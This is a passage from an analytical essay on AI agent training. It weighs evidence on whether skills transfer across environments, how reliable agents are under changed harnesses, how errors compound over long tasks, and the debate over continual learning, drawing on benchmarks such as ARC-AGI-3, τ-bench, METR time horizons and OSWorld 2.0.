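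| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

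Even the 3-point average slightly overstates how well skills carry over, because much of it comes from BabyAI, where training in any other environment helped. Without the scores on BabyAI, the 7B model's average gain in environments it hadn't practised in falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Practice elsewhere didn't improve average performance on SearchQA and slightly reduced it on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking and sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives an agent no clue about what to try instead.

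The largest gain, in WebShop after training in SearchQA, most likely came from better searching. Before training, the model tended to paste a customer's whole request into WebShop's search box, which returned many irrelevant products. In SearchQA it learned to search for the key details and pick the useful information out of the results, which also works in WebShop. Training in WebShop helped much less in SearchQA, adding only 2.1 points.

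Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in another. Practice in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list. In WebShop, which has no such list, the model often failed to produce a valid action. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't account for the 3B model, whose WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%. With so few models, it is hard to tell which of these effects would recur.

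### Practice in several environments

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in two environments in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The second stage lowered the model's score in the first environment by only about 2 points on average, and in the best cases by almost nothing. For example, a model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3% in WebShop, down from 86.5% before the second stage. It scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% of a model trained only there.

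An agent that was learning how to learn should do better in its second environment because of the first. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model trained in sequence had a lower final score in the second environment than a model trained only there. Over all 20 pairs, its score was about 2 points lower on average. Xi and colleagues write that models trained in sequence matched or exceeded those trained in a single environment. The scores are close to a match, but they give no sign that experience in one environment prepared the model to master the next. The first environment may still have helped the model learn faster without raising its final score.

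Training in a second environment added little transfer to the remaining three. Their scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The order of training sometimes mattered a great deal. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6%, while the reverse order gave 25%. Training in BabyAI also still lowered WebShop scores. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but adding BabyAI reduced it to 23%, below the untrained model's score.

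Xi and colleagues also trained the model on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments, and it performed about as well as when it trained in the five one after another. This is useful for a developer who wants one agent for several jobs. It isn't evidence of transfer, though, because the model had trained in every environment it was tested in, and a model that had learned five separate, narrow skills would get the same scores.

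### Hundreds of puzzle environments

Going from one environment to two is a very small step if the benefit appears at hundreds or thousands. Zeng and colleagues tested a much wider range with RLVE, their collection of 400 puzzle generators that adjust difficulty as a model improves. They set aside 50 of these environments at random and drew 2,500 test problems from them. They trained four models separately on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments, each containing the smaller ones, and kept the rest of the setup the same.

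All four models kept improving on the 50 held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. The amount of practice can't explain this, because a single generator can produce unlimited problems. This directly supports the idea that variety matters.

However, the puzzles are much simpler than agent work. The model reads a problem, such as a Sudoku grid or a list to sort, and writes an answer. It takes no actions along the way, so it never sees their consequences or has to recover from a mistake. The 400 environments differ in their mathematics and logic but share one interface. Zhang and colleagues require an environment to have rules that an agent can explore by acting. By that standard, the 400 are closer to a wide range of tasks than of environments.

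It is also unclear how unfamiliar the held-out puzzles were. A random draw of 50 puzzles from a collection of 400 will probably leave similar ones behind, such as another problem about finding a route through a network. A training set of 256 puzzles is more likely than a set of 4 to include one similar to any given test puzzle. The improvement could therefore come from better coverage, more general reasoning, or both.

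Another of Zeng and colleagues' experiments used tests from outside the collection. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours added only 0.49 points. The researchers had not designed the environments to resemble the benchmarks, so the gain shows real, though modest, transfer. But the new training also used different problems and controlled their difficulty differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a greater variety of environments. The models in all these experiments were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

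### A simulated customer-support job

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports more transfer from a single, more detailed environment. All six authors work at Surge AI, which built the environment, so they have a commercial reason to show that such environments teach general skills. Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and rules about which components fit together. One task requires the agent to notice that a customer's motherboard won't fit the chosen case, recommend a replacement and work out the new price.

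The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each. A language model graded each final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. When pass rates were calculated on Corecraft's own tasks, a response passed only if it met every criterion.

| Test | Relation to the training | Before | After |
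|---|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | New tasks, same environment | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Customer service at another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | Short tests of calling several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting, because that test includes jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework. The model also became more consistent on it, completing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training. It took an average of 33 turns per task, up from 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

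GLM 4.6 kept a larger share of its gain outside its training environment than Xi and colleagues' 7B model did. GLM 4.6 improved by 11.4 points on Corecraft, where it was trained, and by 6.8 on Toolathlon, while the 7B model improved by 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. One plausible reason is that GLM 4.6 could already use tools, so the training improved habits that help in most software, such as checking a result before answering. A small model that starts with a low score has more to gain from learning the peculiarities of one game.

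A workshop abstract by Mehta and colleagues (Mehta 2026, *Corecraft*) attributes the transfer to Corecraft's varied tasks, expert grading criteria and realistic workflows, whereas the full paper calls these features consistent with it. The cautious version is better supported, because the team trained one model in one environment and left comparisons with simplified versions of Corecraft for future work. A cruder simulation might have taught the same habits. The team also writes that the Toolathlon gains were broadest in work with a similar structure to Corecraft's, but their breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores, so a reader can't check where it improved.

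### Games without instructions

In all of these experiments, the agent starts with a stated goal, but the games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come with neither a goal nor instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier ones.

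ARC Prize hired developers to invent the games and keep them different from one another. It treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers also avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, deliberately giving the private games a wider and mostly different set of mechanics.

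The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game without having seen it before. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level.

The scoring rewards learning from little experience. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

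S = (h / a)²,

with a small bonus available for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed one level in 200, because it could have completed several very inefficiently.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the revised results. Progress was slow at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

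These scores aren't perfectly comparable, because ARC Prize changed its standard prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, to encourage models to carry notes from one turn to the next (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain much of the later rise.

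The harness made a much bigger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one treats every company's model alike and preserves only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same reasoning setting, it raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the best score at any setting was 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both scores come from the standard harness.

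The 99.9% is a meaningful result because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about any game. Some other harnesses do contain strategies for particular games, and one of these took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The gap between Astra's scores suggests that it could work out nearly all the rules, but lost track of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar handicap. The Decoder reports that the standard harness discarded its reasoning after every action, and OpenAI claimed that Sol could beat Opus 5 with its reasoning preserved. Some of the apparent leap in learning ability between models may therefore come from differences in how well they cope with losing their earlier reasoning.

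### What Astra learned, and whether it had practised

Astra's notes and programs reveal more about how it learned than its scores do. It invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, in which "retract10 to2" recorded a change to one of the mechanisms on the screen. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code, and it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards. It added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another script to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks like learning a game's rules by experiment. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had already done something similar by translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections.

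With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. But the measure covers only actions, so Astra could consider each move at length without penalty. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in that test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

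For reading (b), about learning unfamiliar things as people do, this is the best evidence so far that an agent can work out new rules from little experience within a session. Chollet's definition also covers the experience an agent had before the test, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Developers could train a model on thousands of generated games with coloured grids, unlabelled keys and hidden goals. The model would then know the general form of the private games, even if it had never seen those particular games.

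*ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, by accident or by design, with the two earlier versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper describes an attempt by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC, but used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers in its reasoning. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much of its score came from that.

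No comparable evidence is available for Astra. The timing fits related training, since scores stayed below 2% until well after the demonstration games were released and then rose very quickly. It also fits a general improvement in reasoning, which is how ARC Prize explained Opus 5's lead. Keeping the private games different from the public ones makes narrow imitation less useful, but a developer could still generate a much wider range of games than the 25 examples.

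If Astra did practise on many such games, the result would still support environment scaling. Xi and colleagues' models barely improved in four environments after practising in one. Mastery of 55 private games after practice on thousands of others would show that enough variety can teach an agent to work out new rules, at least within one family of games. It would not show that the agent could do the same in an unfamiliar hospital booking system, where the goals are less clear and other people change the records. If Astra had no related practice, its success would be stronger evidence of a general ability, because the skill must have come from training on quite different material.

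### From small open models to secret training

Open experiments may understate how well skills transfer in the best commercial models. Five environments are very few, and training a small model intensively in one of them encourages it to specialise. Larger models start with more knowledge, which may help them recognise that a problem in new software resembles one they have solved before. The Corecraft result suggests this. Xi and colleagues did find almost the same transfer at 3 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but that range is too narrow to predict what happens in a model many times larger.

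There are also reasons to expect the results to overstate how well skills carry over. A weak model can gain several points in an unfamiliar environment just by learning to issue valid commands and to keep going until the task is finished. A leading model already does these things, so the same training would help it less, and its remaining failures may depend on knowledge specific to each job. The held-back environments may also be more familiar than they look. WebShop and ALFWorld have been public for years, so a model's pre-training text could include descriptions of them even if the model never practised in them.

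Outsiders usually can't tell which environments a commercial model was trained in. A high score on a new customer-service test could mean that the model's skills transfer, or that its developer bought 50 similar environments. The difference matters less for reading (a), about doing most computer work, as long as developers can keep buying environments for each kind of job, but it is essential for reading (b). A company could test for transfer by excluding a whole area, such as hospital software, from training and reporting how performance there changes as it adds environments from other areas. This would repeat Zeng and colleagues' experiment with 1 to 256 environments, using real work instead of puzzles.

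## Brittle tool use and errors over long tasks

An agent can also fail in software it has practised on. For example, an agent that has learned to correct expenses workbooks may fail when someone renames the tool it uses to write in cells. It may correct the March workbook on Monday and get an identical copy wrong on Tuesday. Or it may handle any one month well but, when asked to reconcile the whole year, make a small mistake in February that makes every later month wrong. An average pass rate doesn't distinguish these problems, which have different causes and probably need different remedies.

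### When tools or instructions change

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent comes to depend on the harness it trains in. They divided a harness into five parts: the system instructions, the tool interface, the format of results, the handling of long histories and the working procedure. Each part had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The simplest tool interface used plain tool names such as "execute_bash", while the hardest used meaningless identifiers and included decoy tools that did nothing.

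The team trained models on office-style tasks with files in 18 harnesses. Each harness combined versions of several parts, and any two versions of different parts appeared together in exactly two harnesses. They then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which they had kept out of training. Averaged over three benchmarks and both kinds of test, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% before training, 29.8% after GRPO in a single harness and 39.0% after GRPO in all 18.

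Results for a model with 30 billion parameters on one of the benchmarks show where the advantage lies:

| GRPO training | Single training harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one harness | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| In 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

In the new combinations, the model trained in one harness lost about a fifth of its score, while the model trained in 18 harnesses lost almost nothing. But the 18-harness model had already been trained on every part of those combinations. In Claude Code, which is a harder test, the 18-harness model's advantage shrank to 3.6 points.

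In two of twelve comparisons, a model trained in a single harness scored lower in Claude Code than it had with no training. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 6.8% to 5.8% on a set of professional tasks, and the 30-billion-parameter model fell from 51.5% to 50.3% on another benchmark. Both drops are small enough to be noise, and scores rose in the other ten comparisons.

The size of the benefit also depends on which single harness serves as the comparison. Bai and colleagues tried three others with the 4-billion-parameter model, and all three did better than the one in the main results. The best was an awkward harness with decoy tools, cluttered output, heavily shortened histories and compulsory progress checks. After training in it, the model averaged 36.1% in Claude Code, close to the 37.2% it averaged after training in 18 harnesses, although training in 18 kept a lead of 5 points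 in the new combinations. Training in all 243 with the same budget did worse than training in the chosen 18, so adding variety can also leave too little practice in each harness.

Zhang and colleagues write that agents' performance often collapses after a change of environment, and they would count a renamed tool as such a change. A loss of a fifth is serious but too small to call a collapse.

Leading commercial models seem to cope better with changed tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service test τ²-bench. In τ-bench's airline tasks, they changed names such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", turned 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wrapped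 each result in an extra layer of data. Most models did nearly as well as before the changes.

These changes were much milder than meaningless names and decoys, and the agent could read the new names in its tool descriptions. Commercial developers may also have trained their models in many harnesses. Larger changes to a harness still affect the best models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed when the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

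Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls, and again most models' performance fell little. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the 20% rate suggests, because the testing software in the published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the code runs as written, about one fault in ten remains after the retries, and the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls.

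Rewording the requests hurt performance more. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each task as a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. Most leading models coped with this on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline booking system in τ-bench leaves few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on the open web an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the task, in which case the agent was not at fault.

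### Succeeding every time

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week needs it to succeed each week. In 2024, Yao and his collaborators introduced a measure of this, pass^k, along with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success. For a task that the agent completes with probability p, if the attempts are independent,

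pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Testers estimate pass^k by running a task more than k times and calculating the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 60%.

Two agents with the same average pass rate can differ enormously on this measure:

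| Agent | Average pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes 60% of the tasks, never the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Completes every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99% | 8% |

An employer can find out which jobs the consistent agent can do and give it only those, but someone has to check every job the erratic agent does.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models, even though they had switched off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The models spanned about two years of releases, during which accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. An overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This score combined consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

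Part of this result follows from the definition of consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every attempt has the same outcome and 0 when half of them succeed. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. If a new model starts completing a previously impossible task half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though its pass^5 rises from 0 to 3%. The measure is useful for predicting what an agent will do, but it can stay flat while the number of tasks the agent can reliably complete changes. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

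METR, a research organisation, has also collected repeated runs. It measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes two analyses of METR's data. Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding once is about 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, agents therefore look more like the consistent agent in the table than the erratic one, and many of their failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

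### How small errors add up

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If it must get every step right and succeeds at each with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% would complete it 90% of the time. A test of single steps would barely detect the difference between these agents, even though the second is more than twice as likely to complete the long task.

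Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, for instance, has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

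The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%,

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀.

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. These stricter horizons matter more than the 50% one for reading (a), which is about doing most computer work.

Ord's half-life model was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when he wrote. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times, and the gap later widened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but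 METR's figure was 27.

### Why the half-life model misses

METR reads both horizons off a curve fitted to results from tasks of many lengths, so the 27 minutes depends partly on the shape of that curve. Still, one possible explanation for a gap of more than three to one is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. An agent might fail because it misunderstands the job at the start, but be fairly unlikely to fail once it has understood it. Such an agent would do worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted curves that allow the risk to change and found that it declined for both people and leading models, more steeply for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this analysis and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis.

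However, Ord had already noted in his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. The risk is constant within every task, but over the whole collection the agent's 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18 instead of 0.32. As tasks get longer, failures on the hard ones quickly bring the success rate below 80%, and successes on the easy ones then slow its decline.

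Zhao proves that METR's usual curve cannot distinguish these explanations whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5. Either a mixture of constant risks or a mixture of tasks in which the risk rises could have produced such a curve.

Repeated runs can help distinguish constant risk within a task from risk that falls as the task goes on. Suppose the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If risk falls during a task, the two short runs should both succeed less often than the single long one, because they include the riskier early part twice. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older version of the data, the evidence pointed to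 rising risk. The newer version gave a similar result for some models, but that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

This single-author preprint relies on assumptions that METR's data can't test, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. A better approach is to observe the same kind of task at several lengths, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did with 10,664 recorded attempts. A constant risk of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the model was nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

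The mixture explanation would predict this pattern of steady risk within each kind of task and large differences between kinds. But the study compared constant risk only with a sudden threshold and a straight-line decline, so it didn't test gradually falling risk. If the mixture explanation is right, many of Claude Opus 4.5's failures on half-hour tasks come from kinds of work it does badly. A developer could then raise its 80% horizon more by finding and fixing those weaknesses than by making it slightly more careful at everything.

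### Long tasks on a real desktop

METR's tasks are mostly about software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June, covers a wider range of computer work, including finance, research, video editing and form-filling. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

One task is much like entering Marta's Lisbon receipts. The agent has to read the company's policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, get employee details from an earlier report and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. In one attempt, the agent read the rules and checked the bank charges, but submitted the claim with errors in some fields and incomplete supporting documents.

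Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and full completion requires passing all of them. An agent that independently passed each of 27 checkpoints 94% of the time would earn 94% partial credit but complete only 19% of its tasks.

More computing increased the number of completed tasks more than it increased partial credit. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit and completed 13% of the tasks, at about $25 per task. Opus 4.8 generated six times as many tokens and cost about $72 per task. It earned only five more points of partial credit, but completed over 50% more tasks.

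The agents completed fewer of the longer tasks, as one would expect if errors compound. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But errors that accumulate over hours can't explain why the shorter tasks were so hard. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents. On one travel site, an advertisement drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time an agent has looked at a screenshot and clicked. Time horizons measured on programming tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how long an agent can work in other software.

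These scores come from models released before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they no longer describe the best agents. The 54.8% is the right baseline for later partial-credit scores. A model that earned 70% partial credit would have improved on it by about 15 points, but comparing that 70% with the 20.6% would make performance seem to have more than tripled.

Even partial-credit scores on the same benchmark may be measured under different conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results with a harness that lets the agent run shell commands as well as click and type, while most of the official results use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. It also uses a different model to play the user and judge the open-ended parts of the work. An improvement could therefore come from the agent's model, the extra tools or the new judge.

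### Whether agents can repair their own mistakes

An agent that notices a wrong entry can go back and correct it, but the calculation of compounding errors assumes that every mistake is fatal. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, the same rate as if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none, and it completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time.

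People's results on METR's tasks are consistent with this kind of repair. In the data that Ord discusses, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord predicts about 6% because he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of squaring it.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although Ord notes that mixing people of different abilities would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

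Agents have also become better at recovering from errors. When METR's researchers compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model, the newer one was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, models trained in many harnesses recovered from errors better than models trained in one, and this was among the largest differences in behaviour. That finding relies on a language model's ratings of the transcripts, so it is less reliable than the task scores.

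Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to repair. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing earlier work. The transcripts suggest that this share was low because agents missed or ignored mistakes, not because they made few. They submitted work without checking it, and sometimes noticed a problem but carried on with the original plan. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was handling another request, and it kept working under the old rules. METR's researchers likewise found that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to go looking for information. A coding agent can learn of a mistake from a failed test, but a plausible, incorrect expense claim looks correct until someone checks it.

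An agent that could tell when its work was probably wrong could check it again or ask a person. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate than that of earlier models, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. An agent that knows only that 30% of its answers are wrong can warn its user to be careful, but can't tell them which answers to check.

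Developers could train agents to repair mistakes by starting some attempts from a file that already contains an error, or by letting agents work long enough to encounter the consequences of their own errors. Graders that check only the final state already give a repaired attempt the same reward as a flawless one.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site, along with a file that contained a secret access key. Deleting the file afterwards would not help if someone had already copied the key, so the agent needed to check the files before uploading them.

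## The objection that general intelligence must keep learning after training

Many critics think that language agents will not be generally intelligent without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. A person who learns that they uploaded a secret key by mistake will probably check the next upload. An agent may do the same for the rest of the session, but its model will be unchanged in the next one. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed.

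### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) uses this objection to pose a dilemma for companies that train agents on digital tasks. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job under their own direction, there is no point in training them beforehand to use Excel and web browsers, just as new employees don't practice every program they might need. If models won't learn on the job, he argues, AGI is not close. Patel defines AGI here as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

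Patel's reason for the second half is that jobs are full of small skills that nobody could put in a training collection. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

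The first half is weaker, because rehearsal can pay for itself before it becomes obsolete. On the estimates given earlier, a carefully built task costs about $4,400, including the computing to train on it, so 1,000 tasks cost $4.4 million. If an hour of the work is worth $50, the tasks pay for themselves once agents save 88,000 hours. Companies also don't know when models will be able to learn on the job, so they may buy environments in case it takes a long time. Their purchases are therefore as consistent with uncertainty as with Patel's interpretation, which is that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly.

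Learning a skill once and copying it is also more efficient than having every agent learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

Another reply is that rehearsal may be how a model acquires the ability to learn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow, mostly literary collection of text and generalized poorly to other writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things it had never practised, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a rough linear regression. Amodei said that Anthropic builds environments to get the same kind of generalization, not to cover every skill.

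If he is right, practice in Excel helps make practice in the next program unnecessary, and the first half of the dilemma fails. But the evidence on transfer is mixed. Small open models gained little outside the environments they trained in, while GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 after training that outsiders can't inspect. Patel also asked why some companies teach models to use particular products such as Slack if a general learner is emerging, and Amodei said he could speak only for his own company.

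The second half of the dilemma depends on how an agent can get the local knowledge a job requires. Amodei thinks that broad knowledge from training, plus learning within a session, may be enough to match a "country of geniuses in a data center". His best example is programming, where an engineer may need six months to learn a codebase that a model can read. He said that unfamiliarity with the code is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as a written memory. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has no lasting way to help it improve.

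Patel expects the change to be gradual. He predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Amodei saw a good chance of solving the problem within one or two years. If progress is gradual, rehearsal will lose its value for some skills long before others, and companies will have reason to pursue both approaches in the meantime.

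### A world larger than any agent

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument for continual learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems (Amii, 2023). The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy, which gives the best action in every situation, and has to approximate it.

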